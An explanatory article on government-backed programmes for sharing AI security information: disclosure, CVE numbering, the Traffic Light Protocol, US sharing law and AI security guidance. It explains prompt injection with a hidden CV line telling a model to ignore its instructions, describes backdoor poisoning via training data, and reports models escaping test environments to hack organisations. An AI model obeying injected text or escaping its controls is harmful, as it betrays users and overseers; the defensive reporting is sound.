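# Government programmes that bring security researchers and AI companies together to share security practice

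## What these programmes are, who takes part and what they share

Governments run or sponsor programmes in which artificial intelligence (AI) companies, security researchers and public agencies share what they know about attacks and defences. The oldest date from the late 1990s, when American industries began to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which members of an industry warn one another about attacks. Programmes for AI followed in the 2020s. They cover the security of AI systems, which attackers can trick or steal from, and the use of AI to find weaknesses in other software. Taking part is usually voluntary.

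AI developers, the companies that train or release AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can inspect and change their models and see how customers use them. But they cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use them. Security researchers, who look for weaknesses so that someone can fix them, fill part of that gap. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) credit outsiders with a wider range of expertise, new ways of searching, independence and speed. However, outsiders usually cannot fix what they find, and many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know which reporting channels existed.

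Government agencies build few AI systems, but they hear from many victims of cyberattacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can warn organisations under attack, help disrupt the attackers' servers and pass warnings to other governments, according to its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025). It depends on voluntary reports from companies for much of its information.

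### Four kinds of information

General security practice is the easiest thing to share because it applies to many systems and reveals little to attackers. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person while it does so. An assistant that opens email from strangers should therefore have no access to tools that a stranger could not use.

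AI systems can be vulnerable to what security specialists call prompt injection. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so.

AI also finds flaws in software that the AI developer did not write. Suppose a developer's model reads the code of a free image library and finds that a malformed picture can crash any program that uses the library. Only the library's maintainers, who may be two volunteers, can issue the fix. In July 2026 the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, which assigns reference numbers to publicly known software flaws, held a forum on this problem (CVE Program, 2026). Panellists described duplicates, false alarms and machine-written reports so long that they buried the real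 findings. Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, is a central place for sorting such reports.

Participants also share reports of attacks. A developer might discover that an intruder entered its network from a particular internet address, and send other developers the address, the malicious file and the times so that they can search their own records. Specialists call each piece of evidence like this a threat indicator. For attacks on AI systems, CISA also asks for the model's name and version, the hostile prompt and the model's response. Reports of attacks have to be shared quickly because attackers can change addresses, whereas a report of an unfixed flaw has to be limited to a few recipients.

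### Why a model flaw is harder to handle than a software flaw

SQL injection, an old weakness of websites, works much like the CV trick. An attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form, and the database runs them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it can never run the text. A language model has no such separation. David C explains that it takes in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing marks the recruiter's instruction as different in kind from the candidate's CV. Developers can make the attack less likely to succeed by training a model to favour the instruction or by scanning for suspicious wording, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the weakness completely. Ordinary software flaws, meanwhile, are getting easier to fix. Chris Nims of the bank Capital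 One told the CVE Program's forum that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no human changes.

Reproducing a model flaw also takes more detail. Common software flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as failing to check what a user typed (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*). A model's failure may appear only in rare circumstances, and even the developer may be unable to explain it. To fix a fault in its model Claude, Anthropic needs to know the model and version, the mode, whether the user reached it through the website or another company's product, and the user's location, since laws differ. Most of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

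The standard definition of a security vulnerability may not cover every flaw in an AI system. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow a breach of security policy. Longpre and colleagues define an AI flaw in similar terms but add breaches of safety policy and other undesirable effects. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice would have a flaw under their definition but most likely no vulnerability under the CVE Program's. The rules also advise against counting a bypass of an inherently imperfect defence as a vulnerability, which would probably exclude a new phrasing that gets past a model's content filter.

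Researchers disagree about whether AI needs separate institutions. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a disclosure process designed for machine-learning models. Sinha and colleagues think separation is a mistake, because attackers take the easiest route and most AI products wrap a model in layers of ordinary software. They add that software has flaws that cannot be fixed too. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general patch, so engineers block the known attacks and add further layers of defence.

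NVIDIA, the chip maker, holds that a CVE number should usually go to the application or framework around a model, not to the model itself. In the recruiter's case, the number would go to the hiring software, which accepted a model's score without checking it. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record a similar view from its AI working group, that most problems arise in applications. This approach ties CVE numbers to things that somebody can fix, but it leaves the model's own weakness without a number, and other products built on the same model may share that weakness.

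### Coordinated disclosure and CVE numbers

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling everyone else. For the image library, the finder first writes privately to the maintainers or to a go-between such as CISA. This step can fail with AI products. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' policies, found that 36% of them had no channel for reports. The next step is to confirm the flaw. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency's analysts check whether the flaw is present, compare the report with earlier ones to catch duplicates, and work out with the vendor how much risk the flaw carries. The vendor then develops a fix, or a workaround that reduces the danger.

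Meanwhile, everyone involved keeps the flaw secret for an agreed period, called the embargo. CISA may allow extra time so that users can test and install the fix before attackers read about the flaw. The timetable can also change if attackers are already using the flaw or a researcher has published it. If the vendor doesn't respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it, whether or not a fix exists. Ideally, CISA, the vendor and the finder publish at the same time.

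The publication ideally carries a CVE number, made up of the letters CVE, the year and a serial number. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, many of them software suppliers, assign the numbers, and the one whose remit best fits the product gets the first opportunity. The shared number lets a hospital's technicians and the maker of their scanning tool be sure they mean the same flaw. It does not indicate how dangerous the flaw is, so a rising total does not necessarily mean greater danger. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), the analyst Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135 new entries for 2026, against 48,171 in 2025. Gamblin argued at the July forum that the growth reflects better finding and reporting, and that only a small fraction of entries call for urgent action. He may well be right about the danger, but someone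 still has to check each report, and participants in the same forum described their workload as hard to sustain.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets extra conditions for AI companies that find flaws in other people's products. The company must supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate the finding, check for duplicates, notify the supplier before going public and, where feasible, propose a fix. If the supplier does not assign CVE numbers and no other authority has assigned one to the flaw within 72 hours, the AI company may assign one and publish the record.

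This routine is harder to follow for model flaws, because a single flaw can recur in dozens of products built on the same technology, and the finder may have dozens of vendors to tell. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes one solution, FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting site that Longpre and colleagues built. A finder fills in one form there and can send it to the CERT Coordination Center at the university, whose staff can alert the affected vendors and issue a CVE number. A flaw with no known fix is even harder to handle, because the embargo has no natural end. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer delays and coordination among more parties, but the delays would leave users uninformed for longer about a weakness that attackers may find on their own.

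### The Traffic Light Protocol

Much of what the parties share is not meant for publication. Senders mark it with the Traffic Light Protocol, which uses colour labels to show how widely a recipient may share the information. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains the version that an international forum of incident-response teams published in August 2022.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
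|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it, for example those present at a meeting |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force. They depend on senders trusting others to respect them, and the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) gives this as the reason federal agencies do so. Some groups make following the labels a condition of membership. For example, FS-ISAC, the financial industry's sharing centre, includes them in its operating rules, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*.

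An AI developer that receives an AMBER warning may not forward it to a rival, because "clients" here means those to whom an organisation provides security services. Inside an ISAC, only the management may send an AMBER item on to the other members. Unless the original sender chooses a wider label or writes to every rival directly, the warning can reach them only through an intermediary.

### Why companies share too little

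Companies have reasons to keep quiet even when sharing would leave all of them better off. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed this with a model of two firms. Each firm chooses its security spending, x, and the portion of its security knowledge that it passes to the other, θ, a number between 0 and 1. Firm 1's chance of a breach, P, falls with its own spending and with what it receives from firm 2, which is θ₂x₂. If a breach would cost firm 1 the amount L₁, it picks the spending that makes its total expected cost as small as possible:

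P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

When an outside body sets and enforces how much each firm shares, both firms gain because each can get the same protection for less money. In the simplest version of the model, two firms that would each spend $9 million without sharing spend $6 million each for the same protection if they share half of what they know (the dollar figures are invented). Sharing does not always make firms safer, because they may cut their own security spending too far. In one of the paper's numerical cases, the chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185% to 0.194%, although total costs still fall.

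Gordon and colleagues conclude that if each firm can choose its own θ, both will share nothing. If firm 1 shares more, firm 2 can spend less and then has less to send back, so firm 1's costs rise. They reach this result even though they assume that sharing has no direct cost to the sender and that no firm profits from a rival's breach. Real firms also fear for their reputation and dislike helping competitors. In a 2002 survey that the paper cites, fewer than 10% of respondents said they notified an ISAC after an incident, and about 48% said they notified no one. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass flaw reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

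In an example with invented numbers, ten AI developers each find one attack a year. Sharing a report of the attack costs the finder $300,000 and saves each of the other nine $100,000, so every report saves three times what it costs. If all ten share, each saves $900,000 from the others' reports and spends $300,000 sharing its own, for a net gain of $600,000. But a developer that stays silent while the other nine share keeps the whole $900,000, and one that shares alone loses $300,000. Each developer is therefore $300,000 better off not sharing, whatever the others do.

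Suppose $150,000 of the finder's cost is legal risk, $100,000 is embarrassment and the work of dealing with nine rivals, and the remaining $50,000 is staff time. The table shows how each remedy changes one developer's yearly result.

| Arrangement | Cost of sharing | Shares alone | All ten share | Stays silent while nine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $300,000 | −$300,000 | +$600,000 | +$900,000 |
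| Legal shield | $150,000 | −$150,000 | +$750,000 | +$900,000 |
| Trusted convener | $200,000 | −$200,000 | +$700,000 | +$900,000 |
| Shield and convener | $50,000 | −$50,000 | +$850,000 | +$900,000 |
| Membership rule alone | $300,000 | −$300,000 | +$600,000 | $0 |
| All three | $50,000 | −$50,000 | +$850,000 | $0 |

A legal shield, such as the one Congress wrote into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, removes the legal risk of sharing. A trusted convener, such as an agency or an ISAC, takes the finder's name off the report and delivers it to everyone at once. Both make sharing cheaper, but a developer still does better by staying silent, because it receives everything either way. With both in place, sharing leaves a developer $50,000 worse off than staying silent, a gap that a modest reward for contributors alone can close. If the convener sends each contributor a $60,000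 analysis of the attack it reported, a developer comes out $10,000 ahead even if no one else shares.

A membership rule that lets only contributors receive information does not change the cost of sharing, but it removes the advantage of receiving without contributing. It does little for the first to join. If sharing costs $300,000, a contributor breaks even when three others share and gains only from the fourth onward. With the shield and the convener in place, one other contributor is enough. Much of the economic case for a government convener is that somebody has to bring the first members in together, and no single developer profits from doing so.

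The membership rule is hard to enforce because outsiders can rarely tell whether a member had no attack to report or kept one back. Gordon and colleagues warn that incentives to share would need auditing. They analyse their own remedy, in which each member pays the other members' actual losses minus the losses expected under full sharing and the best level of security spending. The convener would need to know every firm's potential losses and chance of a breach to set that charge. The membership rule requires less information, but it excludes small developers that have nothing to contribute. Attackers can then use methods against those developers that the ten members already know how to stop.

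## Sharing centres and the legal protection for sharing, 1998 to 2026

The United States government began promoting centers for sharing security information long before the law protected companies that shared it. In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which addressed attacks on systems the country depends on, such as banking, electricity and telephones. Private companies owned most of these systems, so Clinton told officials to encourage the owners to set up an information sharing and analysis center. The center would collect companies' reports, remove sensitive details and send warnings to industry and the FBI. Clinton left the design to the companies but suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a possible model. The directive described a single center, but each industry formed its own, and the banks opened the first, FS-ISAC, in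 1999.

A typical ISAC is a non-profit funded by its members. When a bank receives an email carrying malicious software, it sends the file and the sender's address to the ISAC. Analysts there compare the report with others, take the bank's name off it and warn the other members, usually with advice on blocking the attack. The members decide what goes to the government, so a company that distrusts officials can still warn its competitors.

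CISA founded JCDC, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in August 2021, after Congress told it to open an office for joint planning. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, which together can observe attacks on a large share of the world's computers. JCDC brings together government agencies and companies from industries that would otherwise hear only from their own ISACs. They write plans together before an attack and coordinate their response during one. But because CISA runs JCDC, a company that shares information there is immediately sharing it with the government, so it needs to know what the government may do with that information.

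### What the 2015 Act protects

Companies worried that customers would sue them for passing on data, or that competition authorities would treat an exchange between rivals as collusion. The Justice Department tried to reassure them by reviewing one proposed sharing programme in 2000 and announcing with the Federal Trade Commission in 2014 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress put this reassurance into law in December 2015.

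The 2015 Act covers two kinds of information, which the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains with examples. A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify one of these things:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as probing a website to see whether it lacks a recent update
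- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a security vulnerability itself
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- the means by which attackers control machines they have taken over
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen information
- any other attribute of a threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure

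A defensive measure is anything, such as a firewall rule, that is applied to a computer system and detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes measures that damage other people's systems or enter them without permission, so a victim may not hack its attacker in return.

To get the protection, a company must share for a cybersecurity purpose, guard the information against unauthorised access, and respect any lawful limits the original sender placed on it. Before sharing, it must remove known personal details that have no direct bearing on the threat. A report of a fraudulent email, for example, can include the sender's address but usually not the recipients' names. A company that knowingly leaves such details in loses the Act's protection for that report.

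If someone sues a company over sharing that meets these conditions, the court must promptly dismiss the case. The protection covers only the act of sharing, so customers whose data was stolen could presumably still sue over the weak security that allowed the theft.

The antitrust clause lets competitors exchange indicators and help one another prevent or investigate attacks. It does not let them fix prices, organise boycotts or exchange customer lists. Under the public-records clause, indicators that a company gives to the government are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and its state equivalents. Regulators may not use these indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities or bring an enforcement action, but they may draw on them when writing new cybersecurity rules. A company that shares indicators with the federal government does not forfeit trade-secret protection or legal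 privilege.

The protection also depends on who receives the report.

| First recipient | Shield from lawsuits | Exempt from public-records laws |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, by automated feed, web form or email | Yes | Yes |
| An ISAC or another company | Yes | Once the report reaches a government body |
| The company's own federal regulator | Yes, for reports about a cybersecurity threat | Yes |
| Another federal agency, such as the FBI | No, unless it concerns an indicator the company already sent to CISA or its regulator | Yes |
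| A foreign government | No | No |

The last two rows matter for AI developers. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, belongs to the Commerce Department and does not regulate developers. A developer that reports an attack to CAISI before telling CISA would therefore seem to lack the Act's protection from lawsuits. A developer that reports to the UK AI Security Institute gets none of the Act's protections, because the institute is part of a foreign government. Both kinds of report are legal, and companies were already sharing with both kinds of recipient before 2015.

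### How the Act applies to AI

Congress wrote these definitions years before chatbots came into wide use. The departments' guidance does not bind the courts, so how the Act applies to AI is partly a matter of judgement.

The easiest case is a stolen credential, such as an engineer's password that an intruder uses to enter a developer's network. The developer can report how the intruder got in and moved around, when it happened and which kinds of files the intruder copied. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice list all of these details as shareable. The developer can also name the engineer's account if others need the name to recognise the attack. The departments' guidance has a similar example, in which an attacker sends fraudulent emails from one account at a large corporation. Other companies can't block all the corporation's email, so they need the exact address.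 The report should leave out the password, since sharing it would help nobody.

In a poisoning attack, someone plants a document in a developer's training data to make the model misbehave when a certain phrase appears. If the attacker broke into the developer's storage to plant the document, it resembles malicious software, which companies may share even if it has never run. The Act fits less well if the attacker posted the document on a public website and waited for the developer to collect it. A "cybersecurity threat" under the Act must involve an unauthorised effort to harm a system or its information, and actions that the First Amendment protects do not count. This attacker did not break into anything, and some misleading web pages are protected speech. The developer might do better to report a vulnerability in its own data collection. The Act defines a vulnerability as any attribute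 of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help to defeat a security control, even if nobody has attacked it yet. Either way, the developer should send only the document, not the whole data set, since the guidance warns that the full contents of a compromised hard drive would probably fall outside the Act.

Whether the Act covers a model flaw depends on what an attacker can do with it. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an AI assistant forward private files, the flaw defeats a security control, and the Act very likely covers it. It is less clear whether the Act covers a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, because the Act defines security controls as safeguards for a computer system and its information, and the chatbot's filter protects people outside the system. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service, which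 may be all a subscriber does by persuading a chatbot to break its rules. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is almost certainly not covered. The Act's protection is therefore narrower than the definition of an AI flaw that Longpre and colleagues propose, and an AI sharing centre that handled safety failures would handle some of them without that protection.

Another doubtful case is distillation, in which someone collects many of a model's answers and trains a rival model on them. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat reports. He says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but would "absolutely" benefit from an update for attacks such as distillation. Developers that warn one another about a suspected copier may be protected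 from antitrust claims, but if they agree to refuse its business, they come close to the boycott that the Act does not allow.

The Act very likely covers a report of a flaw that AI finds in someone else's code. Its definition of an indicator includes vulnerabilities, whoever or whatever found them, and the guidance gives the example of a researcher who discovers a way into an industrial control system. A developer that emails CISA about a flaw in a free image library should therefore be protected from liability. It is less clear that the Act protects the other work companies and agencies do under Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse, such as coordinating their searches for flaws, ranking the findings and distributing fixes. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advises companies that are unsure whether the Act fully covers these activities to consult lawyers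 about other protection, such as the contract terms for taking part. However, a contract binds only those who sign it, so it would not stop a lawsuit by a software maker that never joined. The Act also does not permit a company to test a defence on another organisation's computers without that organisation's written consent.

The evidence of an attack on an AI model is often a conversation, which makes it harder to share. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice ask companies to take particular care with messages that users have written, which are more likely to contain medical or financial details. Before sending chat logs to CISA, a developer would have to pick out the hostile messages and remove the personal details it knows to be irrelevant, by hand or with software. It may also have to send the messages by email or web form, because CISA's automated feed accepts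 only a standard set of fields.

### What the automated feed has produced

That feed, Automated Indicator Sharing, is the part of the Act whose results are easiest to count. A participant's software sends an indicator to a government server in a standard format. The system analyses it, removes personal information and distributes it to the other participants, without the sender's name unless the sender agrees. CISA charges nothing for the service. The DHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, published yearly figures in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

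| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
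| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

The Inspector General's audit of September 2024 examined the programme's decline between 2020 and 2022, when participation fell by more than half and the number of indicators fell by 93%. According to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, CISA blamed part of the fall in indicators on a federal partner that stopped sharing over security concerns after supplying about 9 million of them. The auditors also faulted CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants, and the news site The Record reported that they criticised gaps in CISA's information on the programme's funding.

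Half the participants left between 2020 and 2021, but the remaining 150 still shared almost 10 million indicators. The volume collapsed a year later, when the one large contributor stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 because a private cybersecurity platform joined in March and added more than 4 million indicators to each of the two main collections. The platform accounted for 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal one. The DHS Office of Inspector General warned that the programme relied too heavily on single contributors.

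The legal protection was in force throughout these years, so a lack of protection cannot explain the decline. Companies may need the protection before they will share, but they evidently need other reasons too, such as receiving information worth having. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024) reports that an earlier audit, covering 2019 and 2020, found that the quality of shared information was not always good enough to identify and stop threats. Participants were complaining about quality as the volume of sharing reached its peak.

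The private participants whom the auditors interviewed for the 2025 report called the system useful and effective. But only ten of the 135 participants the auditors approached replied, none of them federal agencies, and companies that reply probably value the system more than those that don't. The system costs about $1 million a month to run. If it cost the same in 2023 and 2024, each indicator cost around $11 in the first year and just over $1 in the second. This doesn't mean the system became ten times as valuable, because one indicator that stops a serious attack may be worth more than a million outdated addresses.

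The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, takes a more favourable view. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concludes that the Act has contributed positively to sharing between the government and others, who previously had no readily available way to share, and that agencies followed the rules on removing personal information. These findings concern compliance and the existence of channels. Neither auditor measured how many attacks the sharing prevented, which would be very hard to do. Sharing as a whole may not have declined with the automated feed, since companies also share through ISACs, emails and meetings that the feed's figures leave out.

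### Lapses and short extensions

Congress had given the Act an end date of 30 September 2025. It did not renew the Act in time, and the protections lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown. In November, the bill that reopened the government restored them until January 2026, and Congress later extended them to 30 September 2026. A further stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

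Few members of Congress oppose the Act itself. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend it through fiscal 2035, one of which would also have protected sharing during the lapse. A House committee unanimously approved a similar extension in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by October 2026. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. He told Roll Call that he would support a long extension if it came with an amendment making it illegal for the government to pressure social media companies into restricting speech, for example by sending FBI agents to threaten them.

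Paul's complaint concerns CISA's efforts under President Joe Biden to influence how platforms handled posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters says that Paul confuses the agency with the law, which has the same initials. The text of the Act better supports Peters, because it makes sharing voluntary and excludes speech protected by the First Amendment from its definition of a threat. But the Act does not prohibit the pressure that Paul objects to, which leaves open whether his amendment is a good idea. Congress could address the agency's conduct separately from the law.

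Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in information sharing during the year without a long-term extension. Established members appear to have kept sharing, perhaps because they expected Congress to renew the protection. But Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations new to sharing. Many AI companies would be new to sharing, including any that might join the ISAC for AI that the White House has proposed.

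Geller (2026), in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reported that three dozen business groups asked Congress early in November 2026 to extend the Act for ten years, citing the threat from AI. The groups want the extension included in the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. That bill passes almost every year, which makes it a useful way to pass a measure stuck in committee. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal without changes, to give lawmakers time to add definitions for AI. A ten-year extension would give companies more certainty, but it would remove the deadline that might make Congress revise the definitions.

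The midterm elections that month gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027 (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Paul will then lose the chairmanship. Peters is retiring, and the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored one of the ten-year bills. A long extension should be easier to pass next year, but the current extension expires three weeks before the new Congress meets. Unless the outgoing Congress passes another stopgap or a renewal, the protections will lapse again.

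GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 20 November, gives only modest support to the case for renewal. At a multi-day meeting that GAO held with experts from government, industry and universities, several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI. Better sharing of threat information is one of the report's 16 policy options, but GAO does not recommend any one of them. Some of the experts' concern may also have been about data for building and testing defensive AI tools, which is a different problem from companies not sharing information about attacks.

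### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 Act protects particular pieces of information. For wider discussions, companies relied on the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2006. CIPAC was exempt from the federal law that normally opens advisory committees to the public, so officials and executives could meet in private. The department abolished it in March 2025.

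Its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived about 15 months later. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council. One type represents a single sector, such as energy, another deals with threats across several sectors, and a third deals with threats within one region. The fourth is for industries that do not fit the traditional sectors. AI developers, which have no sector of their own, could plausibly use this fourth type. The department has authorised ANCHOR-CI for two years and may extend it.

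However, the new charter leaves out CIPAC's liability protections, the feature companies valued most. They had allowed executives to discuss incidents in a group without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, wants the government to deal with the legal risks that now keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

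The 2015 Act fills only part of this gap. If an executive at an ANCHOR-CI meeting describes a specific attack to other companies, the Act probably protects that exchange. It may not cover sharing the same information with the officials in the room, because it generally protects sharing with the government only when the company uses CISA's electronic channels or is following up an earlier report. A general conversation about which systems are weakest, or which defences a whole industry has neglected, may contain no threat indicator. If Congress lets the Act expire on 11 December, companies at these meetings will lose even this partial protection.

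## The security practices the programmes spread, 2023 to 2026

General security advice carries little of this legal risk, so agencies can publish it for everyone, and since 2023 they have published a good deal of it for AI. They usually call it "best practice", by which they mean measures they recommend from experience and judgement. Hardly anyone is legally required to follow it, and the agencies seldom give figures for how well the measures work.

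### From guidelines to a European standard

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. Contributors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, smaller companies such as Inflection and Scale AI, and research groups such as RAND. Meta and Amazon are not listed.

The guidelines cover four stages of a system's life. During design, the provider works out who might attack the system and whether the job needs AI at all. During development, it checks its suppliers and documents its data and models. For deployment, it secures its computers, tests the model and prepares for incidents. Once the system is running, the provider watches for odd behaviour, updates the system safely, shares what it learns with others and gives researchers permission to look for flaws. The agencies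 put most of the burden on providers because customers usually can't inspect a model well enough to judge the risks. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell its customers about it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) opened an AI Security Center in September 2023. The center's first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (NSA, 2024), was co-written with CISA, the FBI and four foreign agencies and expands on the last two stages. It applies to organisations that run somebody else's model on their own computers, but not to those that only subscribe to a chatbot. In May 2025 the center and its partners added advice on data. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) lists the three risks this advice covers: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling the data it was trained on.

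In Britain the 2023 guidelines led to a more formal document. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, with 13 principles. For each one DSIT names the parties mainly responsible, such as the developer, the organisation operating the system or whoever controls the data. It also separates requirements, which use "shall", from recommendations, which use "should". For example, a developer that claims to follow the Code has to document where its public training data came from, but DSIT only recommends recording the web address and date of each page.

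DSIT always intended the Code to become an international standard. ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on it in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December. The digital-policy project CADE notes that national standards organisations formally reviewed and approved the European standard, which gives it a stronger status than the specification. The December text, version 2.1.1 of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), is current.

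American work on a more detailed equivalent has gone slowly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use. In 2025 it began writing "overlays", which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to AI. The five it proposed cover assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers themselves. NIST planned to publish a first draft early in fiscal 2026. That fiscal year ended in September, but on 20 October the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline. The page's title reflects a September 2026 executive order that directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The NSA's center is now called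 the Super Intelligence Security Center for the same reason.

Guidance from 2026 deals with narrower subjects. In March the Australian Signals Directorate, with agencies from seven other countries, expanded its advice on suppliers in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. That document still refers readers to the 2023 guidelines for wider advice on building AI, so nothing seems to have replaced them. In May six agencies from five countries published the Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), about AI agents, which can take actions such as sending email or changing files without a person approving each step.

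Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed over the summer that models had left their test environments and hacked real organisations. In October, CISA, the NSA and CAISI responded with voluntary guidance on controlling tests and handling such incidents. The guidance contains ten practices (NSA, 2026).

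### What each practice prevents and what it costs

DSIT requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their models, data and other assets, including the connections between them, because an organisation cannot protect a model it has forgotten about. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components. An inventory does not stop an attack by itself, but a good one lets an organisation quickly find every system that uses a data set or software library it has learned is corrupt. The main drawback is the staff time needed to keep the inventory current, because it goes out of date whenever someone retrains a model or connects a new tool. Small customers may also struggle to make suppliers reveal what their products contain.

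Provenance checks establish where data or a model came from and whether anyone has changed it. The simplest uses a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. The publisher posts the hash, and the customer recalculates it after downloading the file to see whether the two match. A digital signature also confirms who approved the file. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) reports that the NSA's data guidance recommends digital signatures. Both checks cost very little, but neither catches a problem that was in the file before publication, such as a data set that an attacker poisoned at its source.

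That kind of poisoning is more expensive to detect. A customer can hold new data on an isolated computer and scan it before use. It can also train several models on different parts of the data and compare their answers, since a model trained on the poisoned part may answer differently. Training several models multiplies the computing bill, and the Australian Signals Directorate accepts that it may be impractical where the risk is low. Testing the finished model may miss the problem, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains the trigger the attacker chose.

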